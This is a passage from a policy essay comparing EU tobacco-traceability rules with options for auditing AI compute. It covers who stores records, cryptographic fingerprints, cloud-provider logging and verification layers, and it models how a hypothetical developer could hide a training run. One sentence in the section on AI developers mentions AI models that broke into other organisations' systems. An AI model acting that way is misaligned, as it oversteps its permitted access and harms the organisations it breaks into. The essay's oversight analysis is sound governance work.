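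Manufacturers have less power over their storage firms than the table suggests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/573* (2018) sets most of the contract's terms. The contract must run for at least five years, and either party must give five months' notice to end it early, except in cases such as insolvency or a serious breach. Auditors can arrive unannounced and get unrestricted access. If a provider loses its independence and can't restore it in time, its contract is terminated, and the Commission can revoke its approval.

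Once a manufacturer has reported its data, neither it nor any other company in the tobacco trade may change or delete a record. Each repository logs every operation on the data and who performed it. Manufacturers can see stored data only when the Commission or a member state grants them access in a justified case. An AI developer that keeps its own training logs has far more control over its evidence than a cigarette maker has under this system.

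### Seven of the eight storage firms

Tobacco companies sent the Commission the names of possible storage firms, and the Commission found eight of them independent under its criteria for ownership, income and conflicts of interest. Gallagher and colleagues then looked for earlier business relationships between the eight firms and the four big tobacco companies, and found links for seven of them. They searched databases that monitor corporate influence, archives of industry documents, the firms' websites, Google results and the EU's lobbying register.

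| Approved firm | Earlier link to the tobacco industry |
|---|---|
| Four subsidiaries of Atos | Atos helped to develop Codentify and promoted it in Asia |
| Dentsu Aegis Network Switzerland | Its parent once had Philip Morris as a client; the group bought blue-infinity, a company closely involved with Codentify, in 2017 |
| IBM | Contributed to a Philip Morris research-funding scheme in 2013; developed its own tracking system, advertised as one that tobacco companies could use |
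| Movilizer | Built a Codentify-compatible system for BAT in 2010 |
| Zetes | None found |

The headline figure somewhat overstates how many separate firms had ties, because four of the seven belong to one group. Four of the five groups had ties, which is still a high share, but five groups are too few to generalise much from.

The study counted any business relationship as a link, whatever its size and however long ago it ended, so IBM's research work and Atos's part in building Codentify each count as one. A similar search would presumably also find links between IBM and carmakers or banks, since big technology companies work for almost every industry. The study made no such comparison, so it can't show that manufacturers picked firms with unusually close ties. The Codentify links are more convincing evidence than the number of links, because they connect the firms with the system that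 the Protocol's supporters were trying to keep out.

Gallagher and colleagues used only public information and leaked documents. They could not find out who the auditors were or which firms the industry had first proposed, so they don't know which firms the Commission turned down. They also did not look for altered records or favours to manufacturers. Their study is therefore evidence about the firms' ties and the Commission's test, but it leaves open whether any storage firm did its job badly. Two of the three researchers had funding from a Bloomberg Philanthropies programme that campaigns against the industry, which is a reason to check their interpretations, though readers can verify most of the links.

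They propose that the Commission should at least disqualify any company that helped develop or operate Codentify. That would apparently leave only IBM and Zetes of the eight. The Commission would face the same shortage as a regulator looking for AI evaluators, because most of the firms that know how to track billions of cigarette packs learned it from cigarette companies.

### Dentsu and the second copy

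Dentsu's case is the most awkward for the Commission, because the Commission itself chose Dentsu to run the secondary repository. It appointed Dentsu International Switzerland AG in June 2023, according to the Public Health Agency of Sweden's *The traceability system for tobacco products*. Blue-infinity, which Dentsu's network had bought in 2017, advertised on its website that it had "integrated Codentify solutions for all major players in the tobacco industry" and called itself a technology partner of Japan Tobacco International.

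So a public authority made the choice, but a firm with ties to the industry still ended up with the one database that covers everybody. This is partly because the Commission has to appoint the secondary operator from among the primary providers, and a firm becomes a primary provider only when a manufacturer hires it. Manufacturers therefore control who is eligible to be the secondary operator, even though they don't make the appointment.

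Dentsu could meet the independence test despite these ties because it is part of a large advertising group. Like a specialist evaluator bought by a bigger company, blue-infinity may have come to supply only a small fraction of its group's income without changing its tobacco work. The Commission could exclude such a firm only if the test covered what the firm had built and for whom.

The Commission's main answer to its critics is that officials have their own complete copy of the data, but this answer relies on Dentsu, which the critics also distrust. None of this shows that Dentsu has misused the data.

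### The Commission's defence and the auditors' findings

In a manual for companies, the European Commission (2018) wrote that it must approve the storage contracts and that the authorities can access the data for enforcement. Its case that public authorities control the system still rests mainly on these two points. The Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026), published in April, concludes that the EU's rules have fulfilled the EU's obligations under the Protocol. It also lists the Commission's tasks in running the system, which are to check the independence of code issuers, storage firms and their subcontractors, decide on each proposed provider within a deadline, and appoint and supervise the secondary operator.

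The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026) evaluates rules that the Commission proposed and partly wrote. Its conclusion on the Protocol is one sentence, supported by a WHO review, and does not work through the clauses on control and delegation. The summary concedes that the EU could do more to apply the parent convention's provisions on industry interference. Its list of duties is better evidence than its conclusion on the Protocol, because the list describes powers that the Commission uses.

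The European Court of Auditors is more independent, but it examined a related subject. It audited the Commission's tax and anti-fraud departments and the customs services of Belgium, Spain, Poland and Romania. It did not audit the repositories or the health department, which proposes tobacco control laws. Health Policy Watch's *EU is Failing to Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade and Rising Health Risks* reported that the auditors had warned of a threat to the independence of national tracking systems. The court's published findings are narrower, though they still reflect badly on how governments deal with the industry.

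About half of the member states have cooperation agreements with tobacco manufacturers, and most of these are secret. In the four countries that the auditors visited, customs officials did not know what the agreements contained. Officials told the auditors that manufacturers can be useful, for instance in checking whether seized cigarettes are genuine. Such contact may well qualify as strictly necessary. The secrecy is harder to defend, because Article 4 of the Protocol calls for "the maximum possible transparency" in any dealings with the industry.

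The auditors also found that only four member states had official data for estimating the size of the illicit market. The others relied on industry-funded studies, such as a yearly KPMG report commissioned by a tobacco manufacturer. A government that relies on such studies depends on the industry for its estimate of the illicit market, even if it has delegated no checks to the industry.

The Commission has no formal role in monitoring how member states carry out the Protocol. BMJ's *Do almost 200 billion unique identifiers on tobacco products facilitate investigations* (2025) pointed out that after six years of operation, there was still no published report on the tracking system's effectiveness. Without one, neither critics nor the Commission can show whether the safeguards have worked or the industry's role has let smugglers escape. The dispute has to be settled mostly by reading the treaty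 and thinking about incentives.

### Do approval and a second copy satisfy the rule?

The EU can be in breach of Article 8.12 only if storing the data or auditing the storage is an obligation of the party. It is doubtful that storage is one. The Protocol expects companies to record their own data, and governments must ensure that they have access to the information and control the system. A company's data could be stored on almost any server if officials were certain to see all of it, unaltered. Auditing is more likely to be an obligation, because its purpose is to tell the authorities whether the system is working, and it is hard to see how a government could control a system without checking this itself or having someone check on its behalf.

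The ban also applies only if the industry is the one performing the obligation. This wording favours the EU, because storage firms and auditors do not make or sell tobacco. Article 8.13 covers "those representing the interests of the tobacco industry" as well as the industry, but Article 8.12 does not. Atos may have a history with Codentify, but it would count as the industry only on a broad reading. The manufacturers, however, are certainly part of the industry, and they choose the storage firms and auditors.

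EU law deals with the ban on delegation by making manufacturers responsible from the start for choosing who stores the data. The directive requires member states to "ensure" that manufacturers sign storage contracts, so formally no state has handed over a task of its own. A better test is whether the authorities actually control the system, as Article 8.2 demands. Otherwise, any government could escape Article 8.12 by writing its duties into law as duties of the industry, and the clause would forbid almost nothing.

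The Commission can use its power of approval to keep out a firm that fails the test and to remove one that later stops meeting it, but it can't pick the best candidate. If a manufacturer proposes a firm that just passes, the Commission has no obvious ground for insisting on a stricter one. Under the procedure that EUbusiness describes, a proposed storage firm also counts as approved if the Commission doesn't reply in time, so an overworked office can approve a firm by accident. In its own evaluation, the Commission calls the whole system very resource-intensive. If officials have to investigate every provider anyway, choosing the providers might not take much more work.

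The second copy gives the authorities more. How much it helps depends on what goes wrong:

| What goes wrong | Whether the second copy helps |
|---|---|
| Somebody alters a record in the primary repository after forwarding it | Yes, if anyone compares the two versions |
| The primary repository drops a manufacturer's record before forwarding it | Partly, because wholesalers' scans of the same packs arrive by another route |
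| The manufacturer reports a false destination | Only if somebody later scans the packs elsewhere |
| One firm runs both repositories for the same manufacturer | Much less, because that firm could change both versions |
| An illegal factory never reports its packs | No |

A dishonest manufacturer would benefit most from choosing the storage firm in the case shown in the second row. Suppose a factory makes 500,000 packs for export and its storage firm agrees to discard the record. A state-appointed issuer supplied the codes, so the authorities can know that the codes exist. If a wholesaler then scans the packs, the router receives reports about goods that no factory seems to have shipped. To hide the packs, the manufacturer would have to keep them away from every honest scanner, and if it can do that, it hardly needs a corrupt storage firm. The design is quite good at making a dishonest storage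 firm useless, mainly because wholesalers' data takes a separate route.

The fourth row describes a real weakness, which the EU created. Because the secondary operator is chosen from the primary providers, it will normally hold both versions of its own clients' data. The Commission could fix this by barring the secondary operator from storing data for manufacturers, or by appointing an operator from outside that group.

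The storage arrangement probably satisfies the Protocol, because the authorities receive everything at once and can search it without asking a manufacturer. Approval alone would not have been enough. The auditor clause is much harder to defend. The auditor checks on the authorities' behalf whether the system can be trusted, they have no second auditor to compare it with, and the industry proposes and pays it. A court might accept that the Commission's veto satisfies the wording of Article 8.12, but the clause still defeats much of the article's purpose. The EU also gains little from it, because Article 8.14 would let the Commission appoint the auditors itself and charge manufacturers for them.

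In EUobserver's *EU is setting up a system to track tobacco products* (2018), Luk Joossens, a Belgian sociologist who was among the first to call for a tracking system, said the Commission could select the storage firms only if the EU changed the directive, which would take five years "in the best scenario". He also recalled that tracking was not a main concern for members of the European Parliament when they negotiated the text in 2014. The auditor clause is in the same article of the directive, so changing it would require the same procedure.

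### Which of the reasons hold for AI developers

Article 8 has no counterpart in AI law, and the comparison here is an inference from the reasons behind it.

The tobacco industry's criminal record has no proven parallel among AI developers. They have had serious incidents, including models that broke into other organisations' systems, but nobody has shown that a frontier developer spent decades profiting from an illegal trade that an audit would have exposed. The nearest equivalent to cigarette smuggling is chip smuggling, and the defendants in the Super Micro case are affiliated with a server maker rather than an AI developer. A ban justified by proven dishonesty would therefore be unfair to developers today. Their clean record counts in their favour, but it is short, and much of the evidence against the tobacco companies came from leaks.

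The parent convention's idea of an "irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry and public health also does not fit AI well. There is no safe cigarette, so a company that sells more of them does more harm. A developer can make money from a safe model, and many of its customers want one. The conflict is more serious for catastrophic risks, because buyers would bear only a small part of the damage. Even then, a developer has no interest in the disaster itself.

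Tarn does have a financial motive, because it gains if its records show a training run just under a legal threshold, or if an auditor clears a model in time for its planned release. This motive matters even without a history of crime. The polluting factories in Gujarat were ordinary businesses, and many of the auditors they hired still misreported.

Codentify may be the part of the tobacco story most relevant to AI. The tobacco companies had a working product before most governments had decided what they wanted, so they could offer it as the practical solution. AI developers are in a similar position, with a much bigger technical lead. They write the software that logs training runs, and they decide what counts as a test, customer traffic or idle time. Even without front groups, a regulator in a hurry could easily adopt a developer's logging format and later find that it leaves out what an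 auditor most needs. Nobody has shown that an AI developer has set up a supposedly independent auditor, but requiring auditors and custodians to disclose past work for developers would impose little burden and would reveal ties like Dentsu's.

The same technical lead makes Article 8.13 a poor model for AI auditing. An inspector can follow a cigarette pack without talking to its manufacturer, but an AI auditor often can't interpret a log without asking the engineers. Limiting contact to the strict minimum would therefore leave auditors with less evidence. A better rule would allow plenty of contact and require both sides to record it, which is closer to the Protocol's separate duty of transparency.

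| Clause | How well it would suit AI |
|---|---|
| 8.2, public control of the system | Well, where a government relies on the records or the audit |
| 8.12, no delegation to the industry | Well for choosing and dismissing auditors, badly if it stopped developers from running their own tests |
| 8.13, minimal contact | Badly, because auditors need developers' staff |
| 8.14, industry pays | Well, for instance through a levy |

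Even where the clauses fit, a law that copied Article 8.12 might do very little, because the clause covers only the government's own duties. If the law makes Tarn responsible for hiring an auditor, as Illinois has done with its large developers, the government has delegated no duty and Tarn can choose whomever it likes. A useful non-delegation rule for AI would have to make appointing and dismissing the auditor a public task, which the regulator may delegate to a body acting on its behalf but not to the developer or anyone the developer selects.

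Legislators would do well to settle this in the first version of a law. Eight years after Joossens gave his estimate, EU manufacturers still propose their own storage firms. Gallagher and colleagues also cite evidence that the tobacco industry has tried to get the EU's wording into tracking rules in West Africa, where a government with few experts might reasonably assume it is best practice.

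## Who should hold the records of AI computing use

Unlike an EU cigarette maker, an AI developer can usually edit its own records before an auditor sees them. Giving the records to another custodian helps only if that custodian has less reason to falsify them, and it creates another place from which secrets can leak. It would probably be better for the developer to keep the detailed records, an independent body to receive a digital fingerprint of each record as soon as the record is created, and inspectors to count the chips.

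### What a custodian can do wrong

A custodian can delete records, alter them, show an auditor only some of them, hand them over late or leak them. Delay matters because if Tarn releases its model in March and the logs arrive in June, the auditor can't warn anybody before the release. A leak mainly hurts the developer and its customers, which gives Tarn a legitimate reason to resist outside custody.

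One safeguard is to send a second copy of each record to a separate party as soon as the record is created, as the EU's tobacco system does. Another is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. A regulator can hold the fingerprint of a training log without learning the log's contents. If Tarn sends the fingerprint on 1 March and edits the log on 2 March, the edited log will not match the fingerprint. Inspectors can also count the chips in the building and compare the number with the logs.

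| Failure | Second copy | Fingerprint taken at once | Count of physical chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Reveals it and restores the record | Reveals it but can't restore the record | Reveals it only if a chip vanishes from the logs altogether |
| Alteration | Reveals it if somebody compares the versions | Reveals it if somebody checks that record | Reveals a false number of chips, but not false figures for their use |
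| Selective disclosure | Lets the auditor read the rest | Shows that other records exist | Shows that some chips have no records |
| Delay | Lets the auditor read the copy instead | Shows that the record already existed | No help |
| Leak | Adds another place to leak from | No help, though a stolen fingerprint is of little use | No help |

If Tarn supplies the fingerprint only when the audit begins, it proves that nobody has edited the log since then, but Tarn will already have had months to edit it.

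### A training run that slips under the threshold

Tarn trains its model in a data centre with 50,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and averages 40% of that over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds.

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

This is well above the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. Then somebody deletes the logs of 20,000 chips.

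30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 0.93 × 10²⁶ operations

The remaining logs add up to less than the threshold, but any of the three safeguards would expose the deletion. The second copy still adds up to 1.6 × 10²⁶, the building contains 50,000 chips although the logs cover only 30,000, and 40% of the fingerprints have no matching file.

The auditor doesn't have to check every fingerprint. If a share *p* of the records is missing or false and she picks *k* of them at random, her chance of finding at least one bad record is:

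1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 40% of the records were missing, ten random checks would find a gap 99.4% of the time. Smaller frauds take more checks to detect. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of records were falsely reported, 3,200 checks would detect it with 96% confidence. The number of checks doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a larger data centre need not require more of them.

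A more careful cheat would leave all 50,000 chips in the logs and change their average use from 40% to 25%. The total would fall to 0.97 × 10²⁶, but the chip count would still match. Only the second copy or the fingerprints would reveal the change.

The worst case is that Tarn never logs the 20,000 chips. The second copy and the fingerprints will then match the original, because both were made from the same incomplete log. Inspectors who count the chips will find 20,000 that aren't in the log, but they can't tell whether those chips sat idle, served customers or trained the model. If the chips had trained the model at full speed throughout, they would have added another 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so the true total could be anything from 0.93 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁶. Running them at just over 4% of that speed would have taken the model past the threshold.

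None of the safeguards can recover a record that nobody made. A law could reduce this problem by presuming that unexplained chips were used for training unless the developer shows otherwise. Tarn would then have a good reason to log everything.

### Cloud providers as record keepers

Having Tarn keep its own records would cost the least, since it already creates most of them and understands them best, but it also has the strongest reason to change them. If Tarn rents its chips, its cloud provider has a separate set of records, and several proposals would give these a legal role.

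The most detailed proposal is *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). It would have cloud providers secure AI systems, keep records of how customers use computing power, verify what customers report and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. It compares these duties to those of banks, which have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

Providers already hold much of the necessary information. They know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because they bill for it. They often also measure power use and traffic between machines to keep the equipment running well. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and found that many of them already use such data to understand their customers' work. Providers normally can't inspect a customer's code or training data, so they could confirm the size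 of a training run but not whether Tarn carried out a particular safety test.

A provider could estimate a customer's compute from these records by repeating the calculation above with an assumed rate of use, or by relying on measurements of what the chips did. The first method is crude but would catch Tarn in the example, because an invoice for 50,000 chips would not match logs for 30,000. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter billing records.

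Telling training apart from other work is less certain. Software in one set of studies identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but the researchers had mostly generated the workloads themselves. A 5% error rate may also be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A developer could also divide its training among several providers, each of which would see only part of the total. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total, and to share some information with each other.

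Later proposals would make these duties compulsory. Under *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), providers would have to log all use by identified customers and refuse large amounts of compute to unverified customers. Regulators would inspect the logs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds routine and on-demand inspections at the premises of both providers and developers.

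Billing gives an independent provider a reason to keep accurate records. Tarn's training run used 108 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 20,000 chips off the bill would cost the provider about $86 million. The provider could send Tarn a true invoice and the regulator a false report, but its own accounts would then contradict the report.

It might still do this to keep a valuable customer. Developers choose their cloud providers, so under these proposals Tarn would in effect choose its custodian, which would create some of the same problems as hiring its own auditor. The main difference is that moving a frontier training programme between clouds is probably much harder than changing auditors, though a new project could easily start somewhere else.

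### When the provider and the developer are partners

The billing argument is much weaker when the provider owns part of the developer, and it fails when they are the same company. A provider with a large stake in Tarn may gain more from an early release than from billing Tarn accurately. If Tarn runs its own data centres, no outside company bills it for computing time.

Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI developers and cloud providers with close ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from rapid progress in AI. Google was then training models in its own data centres, OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic had them to Amazon. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

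They suggest extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and, later, rules that ensure "sufficient independence between compute providers and their customers." A provider that broke these rules might lose its operating licence or its access to advanced chips. They also consider using competition law to limit the closest partnerships. But they don't say how much independence is sufficient, which is hard to settle because the few companies able to supply frontier-scale compute are also natural investors in AI.

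The EU's tobacco test would need some changes before it could determine whether a custodian of AI computing records is independent. It mainly covers whether the industry controls the custodian or supplies much of its income, but in AI the custodian may own part of the developer. An AI rule would have to cover shareholdings in both directions and long-term supply contracts that make one company's survival depend on the other. Since partnerships change with every round of investment, the rule should require providers to declare their current ties rather than rely on a fixed list of partners.

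A tied provider's records would still be useful. An employee at either company might notice a discrepancy between the two sets of records, and a conspiracy across both companies would need more people than a conspiracy within Tarn. But a regulator shouldn't treat a match between the partners' records as independent confirmation.

### A contractor, a regulator or an international body

Tarn could also pay a specialist firm to store its records. The firm would have no reason to want an early release, but it would want to keep Tarn as a client. It would also see only the finished log files that Tarn sent it. A cloud provider measures some of Tarn's activity itself, but the storage firm would have nothing to compare the logs with, so it could store an incomplete log without knowing that anything was missing.

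A regulator doesn't depend on Tarn's business and can punish it for withholding records, but it would have more trouble persuading foreign companies to trust it. Heim and colleagues recall that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services when directed. Foreign developers would have good reason to worry about what else a government might do with a complete record of their training runs.

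An international body would be a natural choice for checking compliance with a treaty between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers notify their own government or a designated international body before they train a highly capable model, and cloud providers confirm the notification before they supply the compute. According to the brief, it can be hard to find a third party that everybody trusts, and one way to handle the most sensitive work is in neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together.

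| Custodian | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the most complete records | Gains most from changing them |
| Cloud provider | Measures some activity itself | May be the developer's investor, or the developer |
| Storage contractor | Has no stake in the model | Sees only what the developer sends |
| Regulator | Can compel disclosure | May misuse the data, or lack the staff to handle it |
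| International body | Suits an agreement between rivals | Depends on states to agree on it and cooperate |

None of the five possible custodians is good enough to hold all the records alone, so much of the recent research is on ways to make the choice of custodian matter less.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six largely independent layers of checks on computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. It proposes them for agreements between states, where a government might help its own companies cheat. The last column of this table adds what an outsider would still have to rely on.

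| Layer | How it works | What an outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of the work they perform | The chips' designers and makers |
| Network taps | Separate devices read data that passes between chips | Whoever builds and installs the taps |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and other signals | The meters, and the analysis of their readings |
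| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Enough staff knowing about a violation and being willing to report it |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff being unable to keep a false story straight |
| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence secretly | The government that presents the evidence |

To be complete, any one layer would have to check that the work a developer declares really took place, that it followed the rules, that the known data centres were used for nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. Someone trying to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so monitoring one data centre closely achieves little if another is easy to hide.

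Combining layers of verification can make a missed violation much less likely, but the benefit shrinks if one custodian holds the evidence for several of them. As an invented example, suppose there are six layers, each with an even chance of missing a violation. If they fail independently, all six will miss it only once in 64 cases. But if three of them rely on the same records, a dishonest custodian could defeat all three by changing those records. The six layers would then be only as good as four independent ones, and would miss one violation in 16.

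The layers also differ in how ready they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judged in 2025 that the three layers based on people could start with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers had made substantial progress. Security features in chips have a poor record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's features, and a maker usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million chips instead, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

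Sensors have improved since then. In November 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reported that a monitor of a chip's electric current flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained forbidden training, including training that the researchers had disguised in five ways. That result concerns the kind of work a chip does. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined the amount of work and found that power measurements alone limit hidden computing only weakly, although additional checks tighten that limit considerably.

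Whistleblowers may be the best protection against a custodian who colludes with a developer, because they don't depend on the records. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Concealing a big training run from so many colleagues would be difficult. But a company can restrict a secret project to a small group, and fewer people may need to know as AI systems take over more of the work.

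### Equipment that both sides can inspect

Some recent designs try to remove the need for a trusted custodian altogether. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines two rival states that each expect the other to cheat. The operator of the data centre keeps all the records, and the verifier, who represents the other side, holds only fingerprints. It would work like this:

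1. Devices on the cables that connect the AI servers to the outside read everything that passes and calculate fingerprints of it.
2. The fingerprints go to both sides. The operator stores the underlying data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random and demands the matching data.
4. The operator feeds the data into a small group of isolated computers inside its own building. These check it against the fingerprints, repeat the computation and test whether it followed the rules.
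5. A short verdict leaves the building if the isolated computers agree on it. The data stays inside.

The isolated computers come from at least three sources, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A hidden flaw in one machine would make its results disagree with the others, which would block the verdict and start an investigation. Both sides can also watch everything that leaves the machines, so the operator can confirm that the verifier's machine isn't leaking secrets.

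Both sides have to inspect some of the parts, and Cankaya keeps those parts as simple as possible. One is a splitter that copies the light in an optical fibre. It is essentially two strands of glass fused together, so an inspector can examine it under a microscope with more confidence than anyone can examine a modern processor, which a factory can sabotage without changing its visible layout.

A missing log may ordinarily just leave an auditor with less to read, but under this design the verifier already holds the record's fingerprint, so an operator that can't produce the data fails the check. The penalty for failing must be at least as severe as the penalty for whatever the missing record might have shown, or the operator could still benefit from deleting it.

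A failed check doesn't prove fraud, since faulty software or hardware could also cause a mismatch. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree beforehand on how to investigate, with access increasing in steps until they can tell an error from cheating. This would matter in domestic audits too, because developers will learn to pass off cheating as glitches if a regulator excuses every mismatch, and will soon stop cooperating if it treats every mismatch as a crime.

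Nobody has yet built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that specialists would point out its mistakes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of the device on the cables would cost only about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but it would still be far from a device that has survived attacks by a state.

A national regulator that audits companies on its own territory could use a much simpler system, because it can demand documents, question staff under oath and send inspectors without first negotiating a treaty. Immediate fingerprints, random checks and a chip count would give it many of the benefits without three sets of isolated computers.

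### Data centres that nobody declared

Even a perfect version of this design requires some trust. Somebody has to guard the building, confirm that every cable passes through a monitoring device and choose the samples fairly. At least one of the isolated computers has to be trustworthy. The design also applies only to data centres that the verifier knows about, and Cankaya and colleagues place undeclared ones outside the scope of their work.

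Finding them requires a reliable list of the chips that exist. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC almost certainly keeps a list of the identifiers it burns into its chips, and that it should publish a fingerprint of the list now. A single fingerprint can cover the whole list, so the company would not have to reveal any identifiers, or even how many chips it had made. Web browsers already use a similar method to expose false security certificates, and its public logs have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

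The proposal is mainly a defence against insiders. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing manufacturing secrets. Nobody has accused them of changing production records, but Cankaya points out that an insider who helped smugglers could try to erase the evidence that certain chips existed. Any such change would be detectable if TSMC had already published the fingerprint.

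An inspector could then read a chip's identifier through test pins on its circuit board and compare it with the list. The identifier would be harder to fake than the serial-number stickers in the alleged Super Micro scheme. If the list contained a million chips and inspectors had located 900,000, they would know that 100,000 were missing, but not where those chips were or what they were being used for. Some might have broken.

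Cankaya finds it far-fetched that the chip list was false from the start, because somebody would have had to plan a secret stock of chips before governments took much interest in them. That argument is persuasive for chips made several years ago, but much less so for training logs. Tarn knows the legal threshold before a run begins, so it has a reason to record false figures from the first day, and a fingerprint would preserve them. Chip lists are therefore a better starting point than developers' logs, and regulators should want fingerprints to come from equipment that the developer doesn't control.

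### Trade secrets and large archives

Developers' worry about leaks is most serious for complete records of a training run, which may include the model's weights, code and training data. Records of everyday use also contain customers' prompts, which for a hospital might include medical records. Some AI companies offer to keep no customer data at all, a promise that an auditor would have to override to sample old prompts.

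Cost is a weaker objection, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing usage data for verification would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it. It also suggests ways to reduce the privacy risk. Operators could delete the data after a few days if nobody finds a discrepancy, or store only a small random sample. Large customers could keep their own logs and produce them on request, and small customers could be exempt.

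These measures also weaken the audit somewhat. If Tarn may delete prompts after three days, an auditor who becomes suspicious in the second week may find them gone. Short retention therefore suits ordinary customer traffic better than training records, which a developer has its own reasons to keep, such as diagnosing faults.

Monitoring through cloud providers raises further legal and commercial difficulties. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics have called identity checks on cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules. It also expresses doubt that monitoring what customers do would be lawful or commercially viable at the necessary scale. Heim and colleagues partly address these problems by limiting the checks to the few companies that use enough compute to train a frontier model, so most cloud customers would never notice the scheme.

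Security is the strongest argument against moving full records to a single outside archive. An archive holding the training records of six leading developers would be a prime target for foreign spies. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that even a developer and a cloud provider that both followed the industry's best practices were almost certainly unable to keep out the most capable state-backed hackers. A new storage firm with a small budget would probably do no better.

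A central archive of full records would also give whoever ran it a great deal of power. An official with access could pass one developer's methods to another or help a favoured company. Leaving the full records with each developer and holding only fingerprints of them in a registry avoids this. A thief who broke into the registry would learn little except the dates and approximate number of records.

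The auditor still has to see some of the contents. She could read samples on the developer's premises, or the developer could run an agreed test on sealed hardware that reveals only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried the second approach in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that such hardware probably can't withstand every attack a state could mount. That risk is tolerable for most domestic audits, because the hardware can stay in a building the developer already guards.

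### Who appoints the custodian

Most of these proposals don't specify who would choose the custodian. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explicitly excludes the question of which organisations should carry out the checks. In a working paper, Cankaya asks readers where the verifier should be, and whether it should have a representative near or inside the operator's building. Heim and colleagues give the task to cloud providers, so the developer chooses the custodian when it rents chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board would have developers notify a government or a designated international body, but doesn't say how states would pick that body.

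The omission is understandable in technical work, and good design can make it matter less who appoints the custodian. A custodian that holds full records can distort an audit in all the ways described above, but one that holds only fingerprints can't read the records. If it also publishes each day's fingerprints, or sends them to several bodies at once, it can't secretly change them. It would then matter little if Tarn paid the custodian, and perhaps not much more if Tarn chose it.

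The choice matters much more for the people who count the chips, install the monitoring devices and decide which records to sample. They determine what enters the record, and later checks can't fully make up for what was missed or recorded wrongly. If a law can require independence for only some roles, it should let developers store their own files and make appointing these people a public task.

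## Approved auditors that the company still picks

Few governments that rely on private auditors appoint them. More often, officials approve a set of firms, and each company picks and pays one of them. The EU has certified many products this way for decades, the United States uses a similar system for audits of listed companies, and the EU's AI Act extends the approach to some AI systems. Approval is supposed to exclude firms that are incompetent or not independent, so that companies can safely choose among the rest. But approved firms still compete for clients, and officials can punish leniency only if they notice it.

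### How a firm becomes a notified body

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. A notified body is a certification firm that an EU state has approved to carry it out. For AI systems, approval works like this:

1. The firm applies to the notifying authority in its own country and names the kinds of AI it wants to assess. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets out a list of codes for this purpose. Remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and generative AI each have their own code, so approval for one doesn't cover the others.
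2. The authority checks the firm's independence and competence, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states.
3. They have two weeks to object if the firm holds an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. If anybody objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the approval is justified, under the AI Act's *Article 30*.
4. The firm can then sell assessments to companies. It has to tell its authority which certificates it issues, refuses, suspends or withdraws, according to Springlex's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies*.
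5. If the authority concludes that the firm no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval, as artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out. Under the Act's *Article 37*, the Commission can also investigate, and it can withdraw the approval if the member state fails to act.

A certificate issued in one EU country is valid in all of them. A provider (the AI Act's term for the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name) can therefore look for the most lenient notified body in any of these countries, which may also have the most lenient supervisor. This makes the Commission's power in the last step important.

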